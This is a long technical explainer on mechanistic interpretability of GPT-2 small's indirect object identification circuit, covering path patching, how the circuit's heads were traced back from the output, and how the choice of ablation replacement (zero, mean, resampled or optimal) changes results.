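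The effect of replacing a group of heads can't always be predicted from effects measured one head at a time. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values from ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.75. The other 118 heads helped slightly when the circuit was working, but pushed the model towards the wrong name when it was not.

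Closer prompts reduce the problem but hide some heads. The rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of only 0.51 with ABC prompts, compared with 0.92 with prompts that swap the two names. But with the swapped names, noising left all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranked second with ABC prompts. Most of these heads' contribution comes from interactions, so a comparison that suppresses interactions hides the heads too.

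A path with no measurable effect may still carry information that the model can use. A researcher can check by patching several suspected paths to the same receiver at once. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the other paths were compensating when each one was patched alone.

### Reading the sign and size of an effect

In the IOI study, a fall in the logit difference after patching means that the path normally helps the model choose the correct name, while a rise means that it normally hinders that choice. Patching the negative name movers causes a rise, which is easy to misread as evidence that they help.

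Publications differ in how they present this. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how models handle syllogisms, reports negative scores for heads that contribute positively. Its text describes replacing clean activations with corrupted ones, but the results caption describes the opposite swap, which, taken literally, would reverse the meaning of the signs. Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which prompt supplied the inserted value and which run each study subtracted from the other.

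The size of a path's effect is usually given as a percentage of the model's original logit difference, which averages 3.56. Patching a path with an effect of −10% therefore lowers the logit difference by about 0.36 and the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 30%. A fall of a full logit would cut the odds from about 35 to 1 to about 13 to 1, so "Mary" would still be much more likely.

A percentage also depends on how far the comparison prompt could have moved the result. *how to think about activation patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that when the corrupted prompt swaps the answer, the logit difference runs from $-x$ to $x$. A patch that only destroys the information, so that the model favours neither name, covers half that range. With ABC prompts, which favour neither "Mary" nor "John", the range is smaller and the same patch would cover nearly all of it.

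For an intermediate receiver, the percentage combines how much the sender changes the receiver with how much the receiver matters to the output. A small percentage for a path into a name mover's query could mean that the sender hardly affects the query, or that the query changes a great deal but other heads compensate in run D. In such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring an internal quantity, such as the name mover's attention to the indirect object, which separates the two explanations.

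### Common mistakes

Token positions can be misaligned when a program runs the prompts in batches, even if every name is a single token and the templates match. The 15 templates differ in length, so the program has to pad the shorter prompts. If it adds the padding at the end, the last position in the batch is not END for most prompts, and patching "the last token" will often patch padding instead. Patching will also fail if someone shuffles one list of prompts but not the other.

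Freezing the wrong components changes what path patching measures. If run C leaves the other heads unfrozen, the toy path from $h$ to $r$ gives −3 instead of −1, because it now includes the route through $p$. If run D keeps the heads frozen, the receiver's effect cannot travel through later heads, and almost every path into an S-inhibition head will look unimportant. Freezing heads at their values from the new prompt is worse, since it changes all of them at once. Software can also determine whether MLPs are frozen without the researcher noticing. AutoCircuit, the library that accompanies *how to do patching fast*, implements edge patching but not path patching, so its results for two heads leave out the routes through MLPs that the IOI study includes.

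A few quick tests catch most of these errors. The model's output should not change if the new prompt is the same as the original, or if the sender is in a later layer than the receiver. With edge patching, patching every connection that leaves a head should give the same result as ordinary activation patching of that head.

An average over 200 prompt pairs can be precise without describing any individual prompt. If a path's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean is about 0.035, or 1% of the original logit difference. That is accurate enough to rank the heads, but a path with an average effect of zero could still have an effect of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest.

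The IOI templates make this kind of cancellation quite likely. A head that always favours the first name helps on ABBA prompts and hurts equally on BABA prompts, so its average effect is close to zero. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extend the method to claims about many paths. They treat such cancellation as useful when the researcher wants to exclude simple habits like this one. But they warn that it can also make an explanation look better than it is, and that a small average can hide large effects on a few inputs, where the model may be using a different mechanism. They suggest examining those inputs separately. A researcher can do this by pairing one original prompt with many new ones and checking whether the path that matters on average also matters for that prompt.

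## Tracing the circuit back from the output

GPT-2 small has 28,512 direct paths from one head into the query, key or value of another, and most of them probably have nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the logits and work backwards. They looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on until they reached heads that attend to the repeated name. At each stage they ran path patching from every candidate head, taking the replacement values from ABC prompts, then studied what the heads with the largest effects do.

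| Receiver | Position | Heads found | What happened to the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (help); 10.7, 11.10 (hinder) | There are none |
| Name movers' queries | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Keys and values set aside by argument |
| S-inhibition heads' values | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | Queries had no significant effect |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | As above |
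| Induction heads' keys | S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 | Queries had no significant effect |

### The heads that write the answer

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect when the receiver was the final residual stream at END. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

This result shows that the three helpful heads push the output towards "Mary", but not how they do it. They give IO an average of 0.59 of their attention, which suggests that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this on 500 prompts by comparing how much attention a head gave a name with how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector. The correlation was above 0.81.

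They also tested the heads' weights. Each head has a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, that turns what it reads at a position into what it writes. If $x$ is the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, then

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}\, x)$$

gives the scores that the head would produce if it attended only to that name, where LN is the final layer normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name is among the five highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they became the "name movers". Because the test assumes perfect attention, it shows that these heads copy names in general but not how they choose the right one.

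Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. With the sign of $W_{OV}$ reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

The search did not go further back from these two negative heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) later explained what drives them. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers "love", which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI prompts, the name movers make the prediction, and their output at END feeds the negative heads' queries, causing those heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

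### What directs the name movers

A name mover could copy "Mary" because of its query, its keys or its values. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the copy score had already shown what the heads do with them. They set the keys aside because IO comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little information about the task. That left the query at END to investigate.

A key at IO or S1 depends only on the tokens up to that position, so it can't encode the fact that "John" occurs again later. But a query can direct more attention to one position than another only if their keys differ. The keys must therefore carry some information, even if only that a token is a name or where it is in the sentence.

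Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found some of this missing information. Their method breaks a head's attention score into a small number of directions that account for most of it, then looks for earlier heads that wrote along those directions. It needs no comparison prompts. Starting from the same three name movers, they found that the name movers use features that early-layer heads add to the IO token. For head 9.9, the relevant signal cleanly separated names from other words. ABC prompts have names in the same places, so even patching the keys from them would probably have missed this kind of signal.

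Wang and colleagues found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 by path patching into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers' attention shifted from IO towards S1. They named the four heads "S-inhibition heads" because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject. The heads' attention from END to S2 averages 0.51. Wang and colleagues determined what the heads pass on through experiments with position and token signals.

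Later evidence supports the choice to trace back through the query. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses a single ordinary run of the model to divide credit for a component's output among the earlier components that contributed to it. Across 100 IOI prompts and the three name movers, S-inhibition heads were among the contributors to the query every time, with a median rank of 1, and among the contributors to the key 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10.

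### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads pass on information about where S1 is, but they do not attend to S1. Some earlier head must therefore have brought that information to S2, where the S-inhibition heads can read it. Wang and colleagues tested all three inputs of the S-inhibition heads and found that the values mattered most. They then patched the path from each head at S2 into these values and found four heads with a significant effect.

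The four heads fall into two pairs according to where they attend from S2. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to S1, the earlier "John", so they could be detecting a repeated token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to S1+1, the word after it. This is the pattern of induction heads, which researchers had already found in other work. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and predicts that B will come next.

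Wang and colleagues tested both explanations on text unrelated to IOI, using sequences of 100 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and then repeated in the same order. In the second half, a duplicate token head should attend 100 tokens back, to the earlier copy of the current token, and an induction head should attend 99 tokens back, to the token that followed that copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three heads for attention to the earlier copy, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after it. The two induction heads were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token.

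These tests support the labels, but they do not show how the heads perform their function in the IOI task. An ordinary induction head would predict "went" after the second "John", which does not help identify "Mary". In the circuit, its output instead carries the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how it does this. For lack of time, they also left out an analysis of the weights that could have shown whether the duplicate token heads match identical tokens and copy information about position.

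An induction head can recognise S1+1 only if something has marked that position as the one after "John". The heads that affect the next receiver, the induction heads' keys at S1+1, should therefore supply that mark. Path patching found two main ones, 2.2 and 4.11. Both attend mainly to the previous token, and they had the two highest scores for doing so on the random sequences. Earlier work had described another induction mechanism in GPT-2 that works through the query, so Wang and colleagues also patched the induction heads' queries at S2, but found no significant effect.

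Chen and colleagues tested the same connections with their credit method. Duplicate token heads appeared among the contributors to the S-inhibition heads' values 95% of the time, and induction heads did so 96% of the time. Previous token heads appeared among the contributors to the induction heads' keys 98% of the time. The median ranks were between 1 and 3. The ranking excluded layer 0, so the figure for duplicate token heads covers only head 3.0.

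A component can contribute a lot to another without mattering for the task, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on ABC prompts. Heads of the published circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on IOI prompts, while other components dropped by at most 19 points. In layer 0, neither group changed much, so contributions measured in a single run could not distinguish the task-specific heads in that layer from components that contribute to every prompt. This is a reason to keep an intervention such as path patching in the search.

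### Where the researchers used judgement

The main experiments, which worked back from the logits to the induction heads' keys, found 15 of the circuit's 26 heads. A separate experiment on the S-inhibition heads' keys found three more. The remaining eight are backup heads, which the researchers found only after knocking out the name movers. The total therefore depends on which experiments they ran and what cutoff they used in each to include a head.

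Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the heads they selected in the main runs as "large" or "significant", but give no numerical cutoff. For the backup heads, they used a 2% threshold and call their choice of eight heads arbitrary. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference where they published the study, gives a total of 28 heads in the same number of classes, so the set of heads in the circuit seems to have changed between versions.

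Results from automated searches suggest that there may be no natural cutoff. ACDC, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), goes through a model's connections and removes those that change the output by less than a chosen threshold. At one setting, it missed both the negative name movers and the previous token heads. A lower threshold recovered them, but also brought in many heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The results also depended on the measure. These searches used the divergence between full output distributions, and when ACDC was instead set to keep the logit difference high, it found no negative name movers at any threshold. Wang and colleagues could find them with the logit difference because they looked for large changes in both directions.

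The three heads from the key path are the least clear members of their classes. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1, but also to the words in between. Head 5.8 attends to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first in the prompt, but by less than 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and also to tokens before the subject's name. Wang and colleagues call the three heads "fuzzy" and suggest that they amplify the position signal from the other duplicate token and induction heads.

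Head 0.10 showed no strong tendency to attend to repeated tokens in random sequences, so that test did not confirm its label as a duplicate token head. On ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the name's previous occurrence, so it may be more specialised than its label suggests. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which are clearer duplicate token heads, help through the values of the S-inhibition heads but have the opposite effect through the keys.

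Wang and colleagues followed the keys for the S-inhibition heads but not for the name movers. If they had followed the keys for both, they might have added more heads to the circuit, although the ABC comparison would still have hidden any that only mark a token as a name.

Labels based on attention can also depend on the text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked a head in another small language model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had classed as a previous token head for IOI. On 150 examples of more varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The labels for 2.2 and 4.11 have better support because the IOI study also tested those heads on random tokens, outside the IOI templates, but random tokens are unusual text too. A label such as "previous token head" is safest as a description of what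 a head does on the prompts the researchers used.

### Why the circuit contains only heads

Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of the circuit because MLPs cannot move information between positions, but they still measured each one's effect, both by knocking it out and by patching its direct path to the logits. When MLPs were knocked out individually, only the first (MLP0) had a large effect, reversing the sign of the logit difference.

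MLP0 has such a large effect partly because GPT-2 small uses it to build its representation of each word. McDougall and colleagues call its output the model's "effective embedding". They cite an observation that deleting the original token embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 does no harm. On a sample of 3,000 documents, the model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later components can therefore get the information they need about a word from MLP0's output. Replacing that output with an average over many names makes it hard for any later head to distinguish "Mary" from "John", and would probably damage most tasks that depend on particular words. This doesn't explain why the model should favour the wrong name instead of having no preference.

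The small effects of the other MLPs seem to be robust. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that after further training of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, no MLP except MLP0 made a statistically significant contribution on its own. It also reports only minimal contributions after training on corrupted versions of the task.

But single knockouts cannot show that the later MLPs are unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which makes "John" about three times as probable as "Mary". Several MLPs may do overlapping work, so that removing any one of them does little harm. Each may also contribute a little, or they may do general processing that the heads need for almost any sentence. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

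Path patching doesn't show whether the S-inhibition heads read the signal from the duplicate token heads exactly as those heads wrote it, or whether the MLPs in between first convert it into something else. Because the method recomputes the MLPs, it would find the same two classes of heads and the same link between them in either case.

### What a backward search can miss

Each later stage searches only for heads that feed into those already found. If a head near the output falls below the cutoff, the search will also miss any head that affects the output only through it. The search may also miss heads that matter together but individually fall below the cutoff.

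Path patching can also reveal what a head passes on without explaining why the head attends where it does. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns. They found no head with a significant direct effect on these heads' queries, although something must make them attend to S2. One possible reason is that the query only selects for the most recent name. The ABC prompts also have a name at that position ("Charlie"), so the query would be nearly the same on both prompts and patching would have no effect.

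The S-inhibition heads also direct only about half of their attention to S2, and the study traced their values only at that position, so it does not show how much information arrives from the others. This may not matter much, since Franco and Crovella note that GPT-2's heads normally attend to the first token of a text when they have no information to add.

Franco and Crovella compared their own trace of 256 IOI prompts with the published circuit. After they filtered the trace to its most frequent connections, 52% of its heads belonged to the circuit, and it contained 69% of the circuit's heads. Some disagreement is expected because their method follows only the inputs that determine where a head attends, so it can miss a head that has its effect through another head's values.

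Their trace also contains very active heads that the original study does not discuss. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds both 4.11 and the S-inhibition head 8.6. The circuit places 4.11 at S1+1, but the verb comes after S2, so this link must involve 4.11 at a different position. In another experiment, removing the signals that heads 0.9 and 0.11 send to later heads clearly lowered performance, and removing both sets did more damage than removing either alone. Neither head is in the published circuit. They may do task-specific work that the search missed, or they may supply general information about words and grammar, which the ABC prompts were designed to preserve. Patching them with several of the narrower prompt changes would help distinguish these explanations.

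## Choosing what replaces a removed component

Path patching shows which heads feed into which others, but not whether the heads found so far can do the task on their own. Testing that requires switching off the rest of the model. Later layers read a sum of vectors, so leaving out a head's vector is the same as replacing it with zeros. Removing a head therefore always involves choosing what to put in place of its output.

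A head has output $z(x)$ at a given position on prompt $x$. To knock out the head, a researcher overwrites $z(x)$ with a replacement $\tilde z$ and lets everything later recompute, which gives the model output $M(x;\, z \leftarrow \tilde z)$. Knocking out a set of heads overwrites all their outputs at once. Wang and colleagues define the output $C(x)$ of a circuit $C$ as the model's output on $x$ after they knock out every head outside $C$. The same circuit therefore gives a different $C(x)$ for each choice of $\tilde z$.

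| Knockout | Replacement $\tilde z$ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the head writes | Nothing |
| Mean over IOI prompts | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{IOI}}[z(x')]$ | Whatever varies between IOI prompts | Whatever all IOI prompts share |
| Resample | $z(x')$ for one other IOI prompt $x'$ | The details of the original prompt | Shared features, plus the details of $x'$ |
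| Mean over ABC prompts | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{ABC}}[z(x')]$ | The same, and also the fact that a name repeats | Whatever IOI and ABC prompts share |
| Gaussian noise | $z(x) + \varepsilon$ | Nothing completely | A blurred copy of everything |
| Optimal | The constant that least disturbs the model's predictions | Whatever varies between IOI prompts | Any constant that later components can use |

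Resampling can also draw $x'$ from the ABC prompts, as path patching does. Zhang and Nanda added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, not to a head's output.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a knockout "total" if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and "partial" if it can still depend on the prompt. Adding Gaussian noise is partial because the component's original output, $z(x)$, is still in the sum. Replacing a head's output with its value on a matched prompt is also partial, because the matched prompt has the same template, place and object as the original.

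### One head under each replacement

Suppose a head at S2 writes four numbers. The first is 5 whenever the token is a name. The second is 2 if the name has occurred before and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 if the earlier occurrence was the first name in the sentence, −1 if it was the second, and 0 if there was none. The fourth depends on the name and averages 0 over all names, with values of 0.8 for "John", 0.3 for "Tom" and −0.6 for "Charlie". The numbers are invented, but they represent kinds of information that matter in this task.

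| What the head outputs | A name is here | The name is repeated | Where it first occurred | Which name it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output (Mary, John, John) | 5 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from an IOI prompt (Tom, Anna, Tom) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from an ABC prompt (Alice, Bob, Charlie) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

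Only zeros remove the information that a name is at this position. An average over IOI prompts keeps the repetition, since every IOI prompt repeats a name. It removes the information about word order only because the subject comes first in half the prompts and second in the other half, so the 1s and −1s cancel. If the researcher averaged the ABBA and BABA sentences separately, the −1 would remain too, and the knockout would remove only the name's identity.

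The table omits the optimal replacement because calculating it requires knowing how later components respond, as well as the head's own output.

### Why the study averaged over ABC prompts

Wang and colleagues rejected zeros as replacements because 0 is arbitrary. A head's average output may be far from zero, and later components may rely on that average as a fixed offset. In the toy example, a later component might work only when the first number is above 4. Setting the number to 0 would stop that component from working, and the logit difference might fall even if the head had contributed nothing specific to IOI. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suggested this reliance on the average as a possible reason.

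"Interpretability in the Wild" rejects an average over IOI prompts because that average would still signal that a name is repeated. The repetition of "John" makes "Mary" the right answer, so a knockout that keeps this signal does not remove the head's contribution to the task. Averaging over ABC prompts removes the signal but keeps the grammar.

Wang and colleagues average each head's output separately for each position and template, because the same position can hold different kinds of words in different templates. The fifth token of "Then, Bob and Alice went to the store" is a name, but the fifth token of "When Bob and Alice got a drink at the store" is the verb "got". An average over both would mix the head's outputs at names with its outputs at verbs, and the result might resemble neither.

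The knockout is partial by Li and Janson's definition, because the inserted average depends on the prompt's template. This seems harmless here because the template does not determine which of the two names is repeated, so it cannot reveal the answer.

The study used different replacements for finding the circuit and for testing it. Path patching inserts a head's output from one ABC prompt at a time, whereas the knockouts insert an average over several. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven circuit studies and lists the IOI study as the only one to use averages. The other six inserted values from individual prompts.

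### Averages compared with single prompts

Miller and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters by running the published IOI circuit with everything outside it knocked out. They measured the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retained, which Wang and colleagues had put at 87%. Resampling from ABC prompts gave systematically lower scores than averaging over them. The gap between the two methods was statistically significant when they replaced whole head outputs (p = 0.00001), but not when they replaced individual connections.

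The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. Resampling is equivalent to averaging over one prompt. According to Miller and colleagues, the original study used about seven prompts per template, so its 87% score depends partly on that number.

The toy head suggests that the number of prompts matters because a single ABC prompt leaves a trace of one particular name, such as the −0.6 for "Charlie". Averaging over $n$ independently drawn prompts shrinks the typical size of this trace by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so seven prompts leave 38% of it and 100 would leave 10%.

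These random traces would cancel over many test sentences if everything after the heads were a weighted sum, because the average result of inserting many single values would then equal the result of inserting their mean. A systematic gap between the two must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the model. Layer normalisation is one candidate. Traces from more than a hundred replaced heads make the residual stream vector longer, and normalisation divides by that length, which shrinks every logit difference. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

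Resampling can also insert a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues show this with the language model Pythia-2.8B, which had to name a famous athlete's sport from three possibilities. It was right about 33% of the time when the whole model was mean-ablated, the same as guessing, but 0% of the time when the whole model was resampled, because the inserted values always came from an athlete in a different sport.

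The same thing would happen in GPT-2 small if a researcher resampled the S-inhibition heads from other IOI prompts. In the experiments that separated the position signal from the token signal, inserting these heads' outputs from sentences with different names gave a logit difference of 2.45 when the position signal was right and −1.96 when it was inverted. A random IOI prompt is equally likely to supply either, so the average would be about 0.25. The model would have a clear preference on most prompts, and on half of them it would prefer the wrong name, but the average would make it look as if the knockout had deleted the signal and left the model undecided. ABC prompts avoid this because they have no repeated name whose position the heads could signal.

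### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so a difference between two scores does not show which one is right. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to models whose algorithm is known in advance. Tracr produces such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, with no training.

One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the answers are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one head each, but uses only the first MLP and the second head. To average over the letters up to the current one, the second head needs information about position, which it gets through an edge directly from the input.

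Whether the edge carrying positional information to the head counts as part of the circuit depends on the knockout method. The positional information at the first position is the same in every string, so resampling replaces it with an identical copy. The head works as before, and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the head fails and the edge appears essential.

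The study that introduced ACDC had counted this edge as part of the true circuit. None of the three automated search methods it tested fully recovered that circuit, and all three used resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, changing two of the methods so that they also scored individual edges. When they defined the true circuit as the edges that matter under resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The earlier study had scored the methods against a circuit defined by a different criterion from the one they used to search.

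Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify the ablation and the measure, as well as the prompts, to define an optimal circuit. For IOI, they advise replacing a removed component's output with zeros if the circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name, and with its mean if the circuit should include only the components that determine which name the model predicts.

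The compiled model supports this advice well, but applying it to GPT-2 small also requires a different measure, because the logit difference does not capture the effect of heads that only predict that some name comes next. The probability of "Mary" would reflect that effect directly. Zero ablation might reveal such a head indirectly by disturbing later components, but Wang and colleagues rejected zeros because of this kind of side effect.

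Their conclusion also does not explain all of their results. Averaging over ABC prompts and resampling from them are meant to remove the same facts and keep the same facts, so both pose the same task, but the circuit scored differently under the two methods. That difference reflects how the model reacts to the inserted values, rather than a disagreement about what the circuit is supposed to do.

### Optimal ablation

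Li and Janson separate two ways in which a knockout can harm a model. The first is deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied, and only this harm measures how much the model needs the component. The second is "spoofing", in which the replacement supplies false information. This information may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, or it may conflict with what the other components supply and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

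Their method keeps spoofing as small as possible by searching for the least harmful constant:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{a}\; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, z \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the full model's, and $g(a)$ is its average over the task's prompts. There is no formula for $z^*$, so Li and Janson start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

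No other total ablation can give a lower loss. Suppose the replacement is a random value $A$ that does not depend on the prompt. Its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the possible values of $A$, and an average cannot be below the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = g(z^*)$$

Zeros, an overall mean and a resampled value give the model no information about the individual prompt, and neither does the optimal constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra loss from the first three methods, compared with the optimal constant, to spoofing.

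Li and Janson measured the loss from removing each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. "Matched ABC prompt" in the table means replacing the component's output with its output on a copy of the same prompt with three random names. They expect this to be the best of the earlier methods at isolating the effect of deletion, so they compared the other methods' rankings of components with the ranking it gives. Their ABC mean is a single average over all the prompts.

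| Replacement | Median ratio of optimal loss to this method's loss | Rank correlation with matched ABC prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched ABC prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing would therefore account for about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation. Zero ablation also gave the ranking least similar to the one from matched prompts, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that it gave noisy results.

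The differences remained large for whole circuits. Li and Janson used a search algorithm to find the best IOI circuit of 1,000 edges for each replacement method. Replacing the excluded edges with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using matched ABC prompts, 62% lower than using means and 88% lower than using resampled values.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compares better with the circuits found by search under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the manual one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since researchers who had studied the model closely had probably found most of the important parts. That is reasonable, but it assumes the manual circuit is good, so the same result cannot also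 be independent evidence for the circuit.

Optimal ablation uses the same constant for every prompt, but that constant can encode anything that is true of all of them. This is a further problem for IOI, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. For the toy head, the best constant might therefore be 5, 2, 0, 0, which still signals that the name is repeated. Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts to remove that signal. A head that signals only that a name is repeated, and not where, could look unimportant under optimal ablation. The real duplicate token heads should still show an effect, because the position they signal varies between prompts.

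The constants may also help the remaining components more than the original outputs did. For circuits, Li and Janson adjust one constant per component while the search chooses the edges, so the constants and edges can adapt to each other. A low loss shows that the circuit can do the task when it receives well-chosen constants, but it does not show that the unaltered model does the task that way.

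### When the choice changes the result

In *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), circuits that worked under one replacement failed completely under another. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges of a model, then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's outputs. A removed edge carries the sender's value from a corrupted prompt:

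$$x_r = \sum_{w} \left[\, g_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - g_{wr})\, \tilde a_w \,\right]$$

Here $x_r$ is the input to receiver $r$, $a_w$ and $\tilde a_w$ are the outputs of sender $w$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $g_{wr}$ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for a removed one. Senthil Kumar avoids replacing removed outputs with zeros because zeros could produce unfamiliar internal states, making it hard to tell whether an edge mattered or the zeros had merely disrupted the model.

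One task was to complete the documentation of a short Python function with the name of its next argument. When the removed edges carried values from corrupted prompts, the final circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B were right at least 97% of the time. When the removed edges carried means instead, circuits for this task scored 0% in those two models, though one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 92%. Guessing among the four argument names would give 25%, so the 0% suggests that the means pushed the models towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

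Circuits in the original models, without the added weights, were similarly sensitive to the replacement when they left out a comparable share of the edges. The sensitivity therefore does not seem to come only from the added weights having adapted to corrupted-prompt values during training. The circuits that still worked when the replacement changed generally kept most of the model. The results fit a pattern in which the choice of replacement matters more as the researcher removes more of the model.

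The choice of replacement mattered little in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They found circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models, and tested whether removing a task's own circuit hurt that task more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the difference was small, only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one of their two search methods. They used zeros as replacements in the main experiments, then repeated the experiments with means and reached the same conclusions.

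Two features of their design probably helped. They built each circuit from the highest-scoring 10% or so of components and removed only those, so most of the model kept its original values. They also compared two removals made the same way, so any general damage from zeros would affect both. Testing the IOI circuit has neither advantage, because it replaces at least 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and produces an absolute score.

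### Which replacement suits which question

Testing whether a component can change the model's answer requires a different replacement from testing whether the model can do without that component. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They set selected heads to zero to test whether the model could do without them, and inserted the heads' average outputs from prompts with the other count to test whether the heads could produce the change.

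Li and colleagues test heads both by zeroing them and by inserting their averages from the other count. They use both tests because zeroing a head may disrupt the model without showing what the head contributes, while a head that can change the answer may not be necessary if other heads preserve the effect without it. When all the Bs came first, a single head passed both tests. Zeroing it removed 91% of the effect, and inserting its average reproduced the effect almost exactly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. When the Cs came first, zeroing even twelve heads removed only 66% of the effect, and inserting their averages scored 0.76.

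For an IOI-style study, the choice comes down to the following:

| Question | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need this head's output for any purpose on these prompts? | Zero, with a measure that covers more than the two names | Later components may fail because a usual offset is missing |
| Does the head supply information that depends on which name repeats? | Mean over ABC prompts, by template and position | The score depends on how many prompts are in the average |
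| Does one head pass task information to another? | Value from one ABC prompt, repeated over many pairs | The inserted names can have effects of their own |
| How well could the rest of the model do without this head's prompt-specific information? | Optimal constant | The constant can supply facts that all the prompts share |
| Can this head switch the answer? | Value or mean from prompts with the opposite answer | A positive result does not show that the head is necessary |

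Li and Janson note that for some tasks, especially broader behaviours, it may be impossible to construct an equivalent of the ABC prompts. The practical choice is then a mean over the task's own prompts or an optimal constant, but both will miss components that only signal something true of every prompt. Gaussian noise is a weak alternative because it only partially knocks out a component.

The choice of replacement matters more when running a small circuit alone than when knocking out one head in an otherwise intact model, because the replacements supply most of what the circuit's heads read. Even when only one head is knocked out, the rest of the model can react, as the backup heads show. A researcher can check a circuit's score by measuring it with averages over ABC prompts and again with individual ABC prompts, increasing the number of prompts in the average until the score stops changing.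 If the two scores still disagree, the result depends partly on how the model reacts to the replacements.

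## Knocking out heads and finding those that compensate

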